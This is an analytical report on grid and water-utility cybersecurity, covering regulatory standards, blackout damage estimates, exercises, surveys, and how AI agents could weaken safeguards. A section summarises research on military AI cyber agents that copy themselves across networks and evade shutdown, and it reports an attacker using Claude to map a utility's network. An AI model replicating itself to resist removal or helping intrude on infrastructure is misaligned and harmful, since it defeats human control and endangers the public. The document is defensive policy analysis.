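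Many small generators are also exempt. A wind, solar or battery plant generally counts as part of the bulk system only if its combined capacity is above 75 megavolt-amperes. NERC now also registers the owners and operators of smaller plants, as "Category 2", if the plants have a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC's *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* says the CIP standards do not cover these smaller plants and lists a coordinated attack on them as a risk to the grid. The attack on Polish wind and solar farms in December 2025 showed that attackers are willing to target many small sites at once.

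The exemption gives developers an incentive to build several small plants instead of one large one, because they may then have fewer security obligations for the same total capacity. Rules for shared control centres would cover some of these cases, provided that the operator adds up the plants' capacity correctly.

Water utilities have no comparable system of binding federal cybersecurity standards and audits. Under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make them adopt basic protections but withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups sued, Sabin reports. The country has roughly 90 times as many water systems as organisations subject to the CIP standards, and many serve small towns. Auditing them the way FERC audits electricity companies would be an enormous task, so requirements for water would probably have to be simpler or come with outside help.

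In July 2026, intruders disrupted water utilities in several states, while US agencies have reported no similar disruption to the bulk power system. The CIP standards may partly explain the difference. But transmission companies are also larger, richer and better staffed than most water utilities, and this comparison can't separate the effect of the standards from that of those advantages.

### Two ways to read a violation

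Each violation means that a required safeguard was missing, incomplete or undocumented. Anyone who argues that strict rules keep the grid safe has to account for these violations. The 2019 settlement is a particularly bad example because it covered 127 violations by one group of companies, even though the mandatory standards were mature. *Insufficient Commitment to Low Impact Programs*, the training company HSI's summary of a 2024 NERC report, points to weak commitment in the low-impact tier, where NERC worries about a coordinated attack.

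A violation also shows that someone found the fault, usually before any attacker is known to have used it. The regulators have acted on several of their findings. In March 2026, FERC approved an updated definition of a control centre, which it expects to help companies identify the risks of their sites (FERC, 2026). NERC's monitoring plan for 2027 treats the concentration of control in one place as a security matter, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC 2027 CMEP Implementation Plan*.

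The number of violations doesn't show which interpretation is right. Two utilities might each have 20 faults. If one searches thoroughly and reports 15, while the other finds and reports only three, the first will have five times as many violations on record. But after both repair the faults they found, the first will have five left and the second will have 17. A fall in reported violations across the industry could likewise mean better security or less careful searching.

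How long faults last and whether they recur are more informative, but the public evidence on both is mixed. One generator's owner went more than a year without registering, and mistakes about tiers have appeared in three consecutive editions of FERC's findings. However, auditors found these faults even in arrangements between companies, where they are hard to see. The evidence fits a system that finds and repairs faults, but often slowly and one company at a time. Such a system is useful against accidents and against attackers who need months to study a site. It offers less protection if someone can find and exploit the same fault at many companies before regulators have warned them.

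Even a perfect audit would leave much of the danger unmeasured. A company can fail because it cannot document the security of a well-run cloud service, or pass without monitoring inside its network. It can also pass a CIP audit when its protective relays have the wrong settings or the grid has too little reactive power, and problems of that kind brought down the grid in Spain and Portugal. Auditors check companies' compliance, so their results can't show what would happen if several companies lost equipment on the same day.

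## Damage estimates, exercises and surveys

No publicly known cyberattack has shut down a large part of a country's grid for a week. Researchers therefore have to estimate what such an attack would cost, and who could carry it out, by combining evidence from smaller attacks and accidental blackouts with assumptions about attackers and repairs. These estimates are structured judgements, and changing the assumed length of the outage can change the estimated cost several-fold.

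### What $100 billion of damage would take

The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

A rough calculation in person-days without power gives a similar ratio. In GovAI's scenario, 100 million people lose power for seven days, which is 700 million person-days. The 2015 attack in Ukraine, the largest well-documented outage from a cyberattack, cut off 225,000 customers for several hours. If each customer is counted as one person and the outage as six hours, that is about 56,000 person-days, and GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times as large. With two and a half people per customer, it is about 5,000 times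 as large.

The Ukrainian attack may no longer be the largest of its kind. Georgia Tech says manipulation of Caracas's electricity controls caused a blackout there in January 2026, during the US operation to seize President Nicolás Maduro. But even if all of greater Caracas, roughly three million people, had lost power for a full day, GovAI's scenario would still be more than 200 times as large.

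Accidents have come much closer to GovAI's figure. The 2003 blackout in North America affected about 50 million people, some of them for four days. Even if all of them had been without power for four days, the total would have been 200 million person-days, less than a third of that figure.

GovAI analysed two ways of causing a blackout that long. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, which can take months to replace, or they could start a cascade and then keep the grid from recovering. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. The main constraint seems to be operational capacity, because attackers would have to coordinate diverse skills across dozens to hundreds of targets.

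Attackers reached dozens of sites in Poland and in the American water attacks, so the number of targets alone is probably not the main difficulty. But they mostly repeated the same few actions. The 2015 attack in Ukraine took more varied work, and about six months of preparation for only three companies. An attack on GovAI's scale would need similarly varied work at many more sites, with the effects occurring at the same time.

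### Why $10 billion is easier

GovAI judges that attacks causing $10 billion of damage are qualitatively easier, and the size of the outage required may explain why. At the larger scenario's cost of about $140 per person-day without power, $10 billion corresponds to about 70 million person-days, such as 70 million people losing power for one day. The 2003 blackout was roughly that size, and estimates of its US cost ran as high as $10 billion.

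Accidental cascades have therefore already caused damage on about this scale. An attacker seeking that much damage would still have to start a cascade, but might not have to stop crews from restoring power. The rate is only a rough guide, because a seventh day without power probably costs more than the first. By then, backup fuel and stocks of food and medicine are running down.

The lower figure is also more relevant to the redundancy claim, because even if a blackout affecting 70 million people lasted only a day, it would mean that a failure had spread far beyond its first target.

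### Who could do it, and who would

AI companies often set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise extra precautions. GovAI concludes that the $100 billion attack is a poor threshold for triggering costly precautions aimed only at that attack. Its reasons differ for strong and weak attackers.

The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack. Outside an active conflict, the threat of retaliation or escalation seems to make them less willing to do so, and AI does not remove that deterrent. GovAI therefore considers it unclear how much the risk would change if AI lowered the technical barriers for these states.

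The barriers matter a great deal for less skilled groups. But GovAI expects that an AI system able to enable such a group to carry out a $100 billion grid attack would probably also pose more serious risks in other fields, so a company that waited for this ability before adding precautions might act too late. GovAI thinks $10 billion attacks may provide more useful thresholds, although it still finds the larger scenario helpful for understanding risks to infrastructure.

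This argument is about where to set thresholds and doesn't show that a $100 billion attack is infeasible. An AI system that made worse harms possible elsewhere would also make this attack possible.

The deterrence argument is weakest in wartime, as GovAI's exception for active conflict implies. The 2022 outage in Ukraine, the Caracas blackout and the 2026 tampering with American controllers all happened during wars or military operations. Deterrence also works better when the victim knows whom to retaliate against, and that was unclear after the July attacks on water systems.

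Mistakes could also undermine deterrence. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, worries about a world in which AI both carries out attacks and detects them. Leaders might then rely on a machine's findings when deciding whether to retaliate.

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by Andrew Faulhaber, presents a more alarming view of weaker attackers. It describes a scenario in which power, banking, transport and telephones fail together in 2030, and argues that terrorist organisations and even individuals might carry out large attacks with AI's help. It cites the 73 percent success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on expert hacking tasks. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios that he expected a major attack to hit one sector rather than all of them at once.

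GovAI and Faulhaber differ mainly over what attackers lack. If attackers lack hacking skill, a model that scores high on hacking tasks could bring in many new attackers. GovAI concludes that they instead lack the capacity to run a large and varied operation, in which case a high score matters much less until AI agents can supply that capacity too.

### Similar numbers of people, very different costs

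*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, estimates the losses from an imagined attack. According to Insurance Journal, hackers in the scenario black out 15 states and Washington, D.C., leaving 93 million people without power. The blackout costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. Insurers pay between $21.4 billion and $71.1 billion, less than a tenth of the total.

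| Event or scenario | People without power | Cost | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 (actual) | 50 million | $4–10 billion, US only | About $80–200 |
| GovAI | 100 million | $100 billion | $1,000 |
| Lloyd's, main version | 93 million | $243 billion | About $2,600 |
| Lloyd's, most extreme version | 93 million, if unchanged | More than $1 trillion | More than $10,000 |

The GovAI and Lloyd's estimates involve nearly the same number of people, so the gap between them must come from how long the power stays off and which losses count. According to *Cyber Attack on Power Grid Could Cost $1 Trillion*, Lloyd's included damaged infrastructure, lost sales and disrupted supply chains, and added up losses over five years. The extreme version of the Lloyd's scenario has the greatest loss of power, with 100 generators out of action.

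At GovAI's implied rate of $140 per person per day, a blackout affecting all 93 million people would have to last between two and three weeks to reach Lloyd's main figure, and about two and a half months to reach the extreme figure. The blackout in Lloyd's scenario could be shorter, because some of the losses arise after the power returns, but the comparison shows how sensitive the total is to the speed of repair.

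Lloyd's also took for granted the part that GovAI considers hardest. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that the attackers in the scenario had to take down only 10 percent of the generators they targeted to cause a widespread blackout. The attack could therefore fail at nine targets out of ten and still black out the region. The 10 percent is a share of the targeted generators, not of the grid's generation.

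A hundred generators is within GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds of targets, so the two studies roughly agree on how large the attack would have to be. Lloyd's assumes that someone can organise the attack and estimates what the damage would cost, so its figures don't indicate how likely the attack is.

The Council on Foreign Relations thinks security measures would probably not stop a determined and capable adversary, but its reasons concern breaking in and avoiding detection. An attacker who did both at one utility would still have to act at many others.

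### Estimating how much AI adds

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated likelihood as well as cost. They built nine risk models, including one for small utilities and one for large ones. Each model multiplies four numbers to get an expected cost per year:

attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

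The researchers first estimated these numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on past cases and threat intelligence. They then estimated how each number would change if the attackers had an AI model with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability.

Because the four numbers are multiplied together, moderate changes in each can have a large combined effect. If AI raised each of them by 50%, the expected cost would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

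In seven of the nine models, the best AI of the time raised the expected cost. An AI system that could reliably complete every task in both tests raised it significantly further. All four factors contributed to the increase across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Today's best AI systems are well ahead of those of 2025, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

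The numbers deserve little weight, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on them. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the models. To widen the coverage, the researchers also used language models as experts, and a human specialist checked for implausible answers. The human experts and the language models gave similar estimates of the chance of success. Their estimates differed more for quantities such as the number of attackers, where the language models often gave a smaller effect from AI. Estimates also varied much more among the human experts for quantities than for probabilities.

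This disagreement also affects GovAI's argument. Deterrence reduces the number of attackers and how often they try, and experts' estimates of both were among those that varied most. Difficulty in coordinating an attack would instead lower its chance of success.

An expected annual cost also doesn't distinguish many separate attacks from one cascade. A hundred attacks costing $10 million each add up to the same total as a single $1 billion attack. But the first case resembles last July's water attacks and the second a regional blackout, and they call for different defences.

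### Rehearsing an attack on the grid

Every two years, North American grid companies rehearse their response to a large attack in GridEx, an exercise organised by NERC's threat-sharing centre, E-ISAC. The latest, GridEx VIII, took place on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop exercise the next day. More than 370 organisations took part, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association. SecurityWeek quotes a NERC executive as saying that participation by small and medium-sized utilities had risen by 70 percent.

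The GridEx VIII exercise scenario combined cyber and physical threats, and included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). In *GridEx VIII*, Graham, the security chief of a power cooperative, describes the exercise as a test of response to and recovery from coordinated attacks across the bulk power system.

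NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026, with recommendations for electricity companies, other infrastructure operators and governments, the American Public Power Association reports. One of the main findings was "growing concern" among grid owners and operators about drone attacks and their ability to protect critical assets, according to Walton (2026). Experts and industry groups told Walton that utilities need new tools and legal authority to defend themselves. The drone threat matters for cyberattacks too, because a state at war can combine the two, as Russia did in Ukraine in 2022.

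Exercises like this can reveal that a plan depends on a phone line that would not work during an outage, or that two companies each expect the other to act first. They are much weaker evidence of how quickly power would return, because nothing actually breaks and the participants know the date in advance.

The companies that take part in GridEx may also be better prepared than those that don't. More than three-quarters of the 1,673 or so American organisations that must follow the NERC CIP standards were absent. An attack on hundreds of sites would probably reach some companies that had never practised for one.

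### Running by hand for 48 hours

In a survey published on 10 November 2026, SANS asked people who work in industrial security whether critical processes at their sites could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without centralised control systems. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest wording of the question.

Of the 696 practitioners surveyed, 15 percent said their sites were fully capable of this and 34 percent said their sites were partially capable. Another 40 percent did not know.

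The 15 percent figure has since been cited without the survey's other answers. An industry group called the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition used it in a report on AI and industrial security a week after the survey came out, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026). The other two answers leave at most 11 percent of respondents who gave a flat no, so the figure does not mean that 85 percent of sites would have to stop. The 40 percent who did not know may be the more worrying result, since a site that has never tried manual operation could discover its limits during an attack.

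If the 696 respondents had been chosen at random, the 15 percent figure would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. That margin doesn't account for differences between the people who chose to answer and everyone else. SANS also surveyed industry in general, so a factory that can't make its product by hand counts the same as a waterworks that can't run its pumps by hand. The result therefore doesn't show what share of utilities could operate by hand.

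Hinton (2026) points out in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that seven security companies sponsored the survey, and that several of them sell tools that monitor industrial networks. SANS itself sells training. All of these companies benefit when industry feels unprepared, though this doesn't discredit the answers.

An earlier SANS Institute survey, from 2023, found that 56 percent of organisations had a documented plan, which they had practised, for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The fall from 56 to 15 percent is not evidence that preparedness has declined, because having a plan for reduced operation is much easier than sustaining full production safely for two days.

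The 2026 survey of senior executives has a similar problem. SANS asked them what would happen if attackers fully compromised their company's office IT. All who answered expected production to continue, 38 percent indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62 percent for a time on manual controls. SANS concludes that leaders are more optimistic than practitioners. This may be right, but the executives answered an easier question, because losing office computers can leave the plant's central controls working. SANS also does not report how many executives took part, only that the sample was smaller.

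The executives' company preparations are better evidence of overconfidence. Only 14 percent of the executives reported routine technical tests of their defences. Office IT security staff had to attend attack drills in 83 percent of programmes, but plant managers and frontline operators, who would have to run the equipment by hand, had to attend in only 58 percent. Among practitioners, 68 percent said that losing one or two key people would delay the response or put it at severe risk.

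SANS also asked practitioners how quickly their most important site could recover from an attack that forced it to run manually or fully rebuild its controls. About half expected to recover within a week, including 27 percent who expected to recover within a day. That last share was 46 percent among organisations that tested their plans every year and fully included control systems in their recovery planning. These are forecasts by the people responsible for the recovery, and Hinton cites research by the data-security company Cohesity that found real recoveries took about twice as long as planned.

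Among the ransomware incidents that respondents reported, 31 percent took the site or system down for eight to 30 days, and another 11 percent for one to three months. About four in ten therefore caused more than a week of downtime, though some of these may have involved a single system rather than a whole plant.

Forty-eight hours of manual operation would have outlasted every cyber-caused power cut in Ukraine, but would cover less than a third of the week in GovAI's scenario.

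## Whether speed, persistence and parallelism defeat the safeguards

GovAI thinks attackers lack the capacity for large, varied operations, and AI agents could supply some of it. Agents work faster than people, can keep trying for weeks, and can run in as many copies as someone will pay for. How much this threatens a grid depends on the safeguard, because a relay, a control room and a repair crew have different weaknesses.

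### Speed

People are already too slow to stop some attacks. In one Booz Allen test, approving a response took more than seven times as long as the attack itself. A large attack could also overwhelm a control room with information. *Surfing the Wave* (Stockton, 2025), a study for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, notes that operators may receive thousands of notifications in a short time during a major event, which makes the original cause hard to find.

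Protective relays operate without human decisions, and the fastest act before a language model could write one line of instructions. Automatic load shedding is similarly fast. Stockton points out that grid companies can already disconnect large amounts of demand within milliseconds, so that part of the defence has long worked without human intervention.

An attacker who can change a relay's settings beforehand doesn't need to act faster than the relay. Utilities are replacing electromechanical relays with digital ones, and staff can adjust many of them remotely. NERC warns, according to Stockton, that these remote tools can lead to more frequent or more widespread outages. A relay with the wrong settings may fail to disconnect faulty equipment, which can wreck it, or may disconnect healthy equipment and spread an outage. But changing settings takes access and knowledge more than speed, and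 human intruders tried to disable relays in Kyiv in 2016. Restricting access to the settings protects against both human intruders and AI agents.

Physical processes also run at their own pace, however fast an intruder works. If a town's water tank holds 12 hours of supply and the pumps stop, staff have about 12 hours to restart them, whether the intruder took a minute or a month to get in. A power grid stores almost no electricity, so in a cascade as fast as the Iberian one, the outcome depends mostly on margins and settings that people chose long before.

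Speed helps an agent most between breaking in and tampering with the equipment, when defenders would otherwise have time to notice the intrusion. After that, operators at a waterworks may still have hours to respond, but a transmission grid may have only its automatic protection.

### Persistence

Human intruders can be patient too, as Volt Typhoon was. Agents make a long intrusion cheaper, because the attacker doesn't have to pay a skilled team to watch a network or repeat failed steps.

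Each failed attempt is also a chance for defenders to notice. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and, if it fails, the defenders notice it with probability d and shut the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attack ends when defenders notice a failure. If they notice a fifth of failures, an attacker who keeps trying eventually gets in about 21 percent of the time. If they notice only one in a hundred, the figure is 84 percent, and if they notice none, the attacker eventually succeeds. Persistence therefore helps an attacker far more on a badly monitored network.

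The formula counts every detected intruder as stopped, but the new rules for low impact sites don't guarantee this because they set no deadline for responding. The formula also keeps p constant, although an agent might learn from its failures.

Persistence does little against a relay, which responds to the hundredth fault as it did to the first. Persistence matters more during recovery. The smaller Polish heat plant recovered while intruders were still active, but it was only one site. If an agent returned after every repair, crews would have to secure each site before relying on it. Stockton also cites a US Department of Energy warning that attackers could misuse batteries that can help restart a grid, making the restart fail repeatedly.

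### Agents that copy themselves

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that a military AI agent that plans and carries out cyber operations without human direction could become almost impossible to remove. They expect states to want such agents so they can coerce other countries by threatening their electricity, fuel and water. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates even after its own government has been destroyed or cut off, which might appeal to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar think competition would push states to deploy these agents before testing them fully, making it more likely that someone loses control of one.

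Unlike a rogue armed drone, a software agent doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition, but it is still easy to switch off while its model runs on one server. According to Dubber and Lazar, it becomes much harder to stop once it copies itself to other networks. It could then split its model across machines in different countries and store each part on several of them. If defenders shut down some machines, the others would keep running and replace the missing parts. Defenders would have to find every copy, and they could never be certain that they had found them all.

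Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence in 2025 that anyone had deployed such an agent. They also accept that a model spread over distant machines would run slowly, because its parts must constantly exchange data over unreliable connections. They think a well-funded state might solve this engineering problem within a few years. Until someone does, an agent must partly trade speed for persistence, because running on one powerful server makes it easy to remove and spreading across the internet makes it slow.

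Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because messages follow published formats. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017 without any ability to adapt. This answer is good where the agent only has to move between computers, but weaker for industrial equipment, because an agent can't tell from a message that sets a pump's speed what the water will then do.

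Another objection is that AI models are so large that defenders would notice them being copied. Dubber and Lazar point to several breaches in which attackers took hundreds of gigabytes without being detected in time, and they think an agent could choose carefully where to put full copies. Copies would be harder to hide and run in a control network. Traffic there tends to be regular, so a large transfer should stand out if someone is monitoring it, and few control networks contain the powerful chips that a large model needs. Most copies would probably have to run elsewhere and reach the plant over a connection that the utility can cut.

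They doubt that an international ban would work. A state can't reveal which software flaws it is keeping for attacks without making them useless, and code leaks far more easily than nuclear material.

Even if all these replies succeed, they show that the agent would survive, not that the power would stay off. A utility that disconnects its control network and runs its equipment by hand can restore service while copies of the agent persist in other countries. Dubber and Lazar themselves rely on this when they recommend that utilities divide their networks into separate segments, keep manual overrides and analogue safety devices, and store recovery instructions offline.

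Their argument is therefore strongest for utilities that can't stay disconnected for long. Few practitioners in the SANS survey were sure their sites could run manually for more than two days. A small waterworks might manage for weeks with enough staff, but a transmission grid needs its data networks to balance supply and demand. A persistent agent wouldn't have to defeat the repair crews every time if it could make grid operators afraid to reconnect.

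### Many agents at once

Many agents working together might disable several grid components at once, which the N-1 criterion doesn't cover. NERC is already concerned about coordinated attacks on low impact sites. Human attackers have mostly repeated a few simple actions across many sites, but agents could carry out different actions at each one.

Differences between sites have made such work laborious. Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint says in Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, that only a dozen examples of some industrial systems may exist worldwide, so studying one was rarely worth a hacker's time. He says writing code for a single target now takes "$3 and three minutes" with a language model. His figure is illustrative rather than measured, and his company sells protection, but Booz Allen's laboratory test supports the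 general point.

Alspach, citing an account by Dragos, reports that in January an attacker who had broken into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude to investigate the network. The model identified an industrial gateway and a platform for managing industrial equipment, then researched how to get in. This was an AI-assisted attack on one utility, but an attacker would have to find the industrial part of an unfamiliar network at every target.

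A hundred copies of a model can study a hundred sites at once, but they can learn only what the files and readings contain. Staff may be the only people who know about a valve that sticks or a repair that nobody wrote down. Agents can also misjudge the physical consequences of a command, and no published test has measured how often they do.

Working at many sites also makes it more likely that at least one intrusion will be noticed. If each of 100 intrusions has a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed, and the chances are independent, all of them will go unnoticed about 37 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, that falls to less than 1 percent. Discovery at one site protects the others only if the utility that notices warns them and they act in time. The chances may not be independent, because a method that gets past a monitoring product at one site will probably get past the same product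 at others.

Copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. If a model misunderstands a type of controller, a hundred copies may all fail for the same reason, as identical backup controllers do. Shared mistakes make the results of a large attack more extreme. Suppose agents attack 100 sites with a 10 percent chance of success at each. If the results are independent, they will succeed at about ten sites and almost never at more than 20. If every copy succeeds or fails together, there is a 90 percent chance that they all fail and a 10 percent chance of losing all 100 sites. A grid that can absorb 20 losses but not 100 is safer when the results are independent, although the average number of losses is the same.

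Real attacks would fall between these extremes. More varied equipment would move them towards the safer extreme, because a model's errors and successes would be less likely to repeat.

### More baskets, or only more eggs

Wind, solar and batteries are shifting the grid from a few large power stations to many small sources. Stockton argues that this could make the grid harder to black out. When a few stations supplied most of the power, an attacker could concentrate on those. The United States now has more than five million solar installations and nearly 75,000 wind turbines, so an attacker would have to disrupt far more sites to do the same damage.

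The advantage grows if parts of the grid can run alone. Stockton wants more microgrids, which are groups of customers and small generators that can separate from the surrounding grid and keep the power on. Enough of them would leave fewer paths for a cascade to spread. Some advanced batteries could also help restart the grid after a blackout. He hopes enemies will be less likely to attempt an attack if they expect it to achieve less.

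Agents weaken the part of this argument that depends on the number of targets. Dispersal makes an attack more expensive because every site needs work, but agents reduce the cost of that work. At the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, a thousand runs would cost $168,000, which is very little for a state. A real campaign would cost more, because this estimate leaves out the first break-in, active defenders and everything that happens after an agent reaches the equipment. Still, protection that relies on a shortage of skilled attackers will probably continue to weaken.

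Stockton warns that AI can help adversaries map large numbers of grid sites and attack them simultaneously, and that small generators are useful only if they can survive an attack themselves. He is most concerned about a flaw that many of them share. For example, between 90 and 100 percent of large battery systems in the United States contain at least one Chinese component. A common supplier doesn't prove a common flaw, but it does make the systems less independent than one would assume from their number.

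They may also share a controller. Companies called aggregators combine the output of many homes and small sites and sell it as if it came from one power station. If ten companies control a million rooftop systems, the grid has closer to ten separate points of failure than a million. Stockton notes that aggregators typically have little cybersecurity expertise, that the NERC CIP standards don't cover them, and that nobody keeps a complete national register of them.

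The shift to solar, wind and battery systems also creates problems without an attacker. These systems send less current into a short circuit than conventional generators do, so some existing relays may not detect the fault. Many older units also disconnect during a disturbance and make it worse, as happened in Spain. Newer equipment can stay connected, and engineers are adapting relays to the weaker currents.

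Dispersing power generation still has a physical advantage, even if AI agents can attack many sites with little human effort. Each small site supplies little power, so losing one matters little. That advantage lasts only if the sites can run without outside instructions and don't all depend on the same equipment or controller. The Polish wind and solar farms could run on their own, but they had too much equipment in common.

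### AI on the defending side

Defenders can use the same models, although utilities were not the first to get access. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic began in 2026, gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos so that they could find flaws in their software. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the discussions as saying that those who decided on access "weren't thinking in those terms". Dragos, which later joined the project, observes that most AI tools for finding flaws had been built and tested on office systems.

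Access has since widened. A US executive order of 2 June directed federal agencies to help local utilities obtain AI security tools, according to S&P Global. In September, OpenAI announced Daybreak for America, which offers its models to water systems, electricity providers and local governments (Axios, *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks*, 2026). On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that gives models, engineers and threat research to 11 companies that already protect or equip infrastructure, including Dragos, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation.

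Some evidence suggests that the models can help defenders. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, and Anthropic says this took far less time than a human expert would have needed. Faster practice attacks let a utility test more of its defences. Wieczorek thinks AI also makes it affordable to design protection for a system that exists at only a few sites, so the falling cost of studying unusual equipment helps both attackers and defenders.

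Finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Anthropic admits that Glasswing has not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and it calls infrastructure "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure*). Repairs often have to wait for a shutdown, so known flaws can remain for years (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*). Sabin (2026) adds in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* that it is unclear how the companies will test fixes without disrupting utilities, or who will pay for the computing. If AI finds ten times as many flaws and maintenance shutdowns stay as rare, the main effect will be a longer list of unrepaired flaws, though that list could still help utilities decide which to repair first.

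An automated defender could respond as quickly as an attacking agent moves, but its response might interrupt the service it is protecting. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, tested such a defender on an emulated plant with three supervisory computers, two PLCs and two water tanks. It is a small program trained by trial and error, not a language model. Every 30 seconds it receives six counts of network traffic and uses them to estimate how far an intruder has got. It can then wait, reset one computer, reset the controls of one tank, or reset everything. A reset removes the intruder's access but can briefly interrupt the process.

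The program learns to keep its total penalty as low as possible. Le and Stadler set the penalty at 10 for each period in which a tank remains tampered with, and at 3 for resetting its controls. A simple rule that compares those two numbers would reset the tank once the chance of tampering exceeded 30 percent, so up to 70 percent of the resets at that threshold would interrupt a healthy process. If the penalty for a reset were 9, the threshold would be 90 percent. Someone has to choose these numbers for each plant, and a brief pause that hardly matters to a water tank could be dangerous in a chemical reactor.

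In the tests, the best version performed almost as well as a defender that could see everything the attacker did. It faced three kinds of attacker, including one that changed its route when the defender reset a machine. But it had a description of how the attacker behaves, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, and a real defender wouldn't have one. Le and Stadler did not study other plants or types of attack, and they left operational safety for later work. Their results show that automated response can work on a small, familiar system, but provide little evidence about how well it would protect a utility from an unfamiliar agent.

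Automated defence could also create a common cause of failure. If many utilities ran the same program, one false alarm could make them all reset healthy equipment at the same time, much as the data centres in Virginia disconnected together. An attacker might try to trigger the false alarm deliberately. Using different programs and limiting what each may do without approval would reduce this risk, but would make the defence somewhat slower.

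Over time, AI may weaken manual control, which is the best safeguard against a persistent intruder. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, warns that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. False alarms from AI tools can also distract them and cause unnecessary downtime. In *Load-Bearing* (2026), Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect AI to replace some human labour in infrastructure, which would leave people fewer opportunities to step in.

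Stockton favours dividing the work between people and machines. Software already makes the millisecond decisions, and AI can help operators sort through alarms, but he doubts that many utility executives would let AI decide whose power to cut. Keeping people involved also improves security, because deceiving a person takes different methods from deceiving a machine. If an attacker has to do both, the two safeguards are less likely to fail for the same reason.

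### Each property against each safeguard

The last column gives the confidence that the property would seriously weaken the safeguard, given the published evidence.

| Property | Safeguard affected | Evidence for | Evidence against | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Relays and automatic load shedding | Intruders may reach digital settings beforehand | They act faster than any agent can decide | Low |
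| Speed | Detection and decisions by people | Six minutes to take over a test network, against 45 to approve a response | Stored water and similar reserves give staff time; automated defences can act sooner | High for grids, moderate for water |
| Persistence | Detection | Retrying is cheap, and some human intruders have gone unnoticed for years | Every failure is a chance to be noticed | High where monitoring is poor, otherwise moderate |
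| Persistence | Repair and manual operation | Copies could survive elsewhere; few sites are sure they can run by hand for long | Sites can disconnect; Polish operators recovered with intruders still active | Moderate for grids, low for small waterworks with enough staff |
| Parallelism | N-1 criterion | It covers one loss at a time; similar sites can fail together | Many intrusions are harder to hide and coordinate; no test has included a spreading failure | Moderate |
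| Parallelism | Differences between sites | Agents quickly learned unfamiliar equipment in a laboratory | Some local knowledge is unwritten; copies may share mistakes | High for small, similar sites; low to moderate for large ones |
| Parallelism | Dispersed generation | Cheap labour offsets the number of targets; many sites share parts or controllers | Each site supplies little power, and some can run alone | Moderate |
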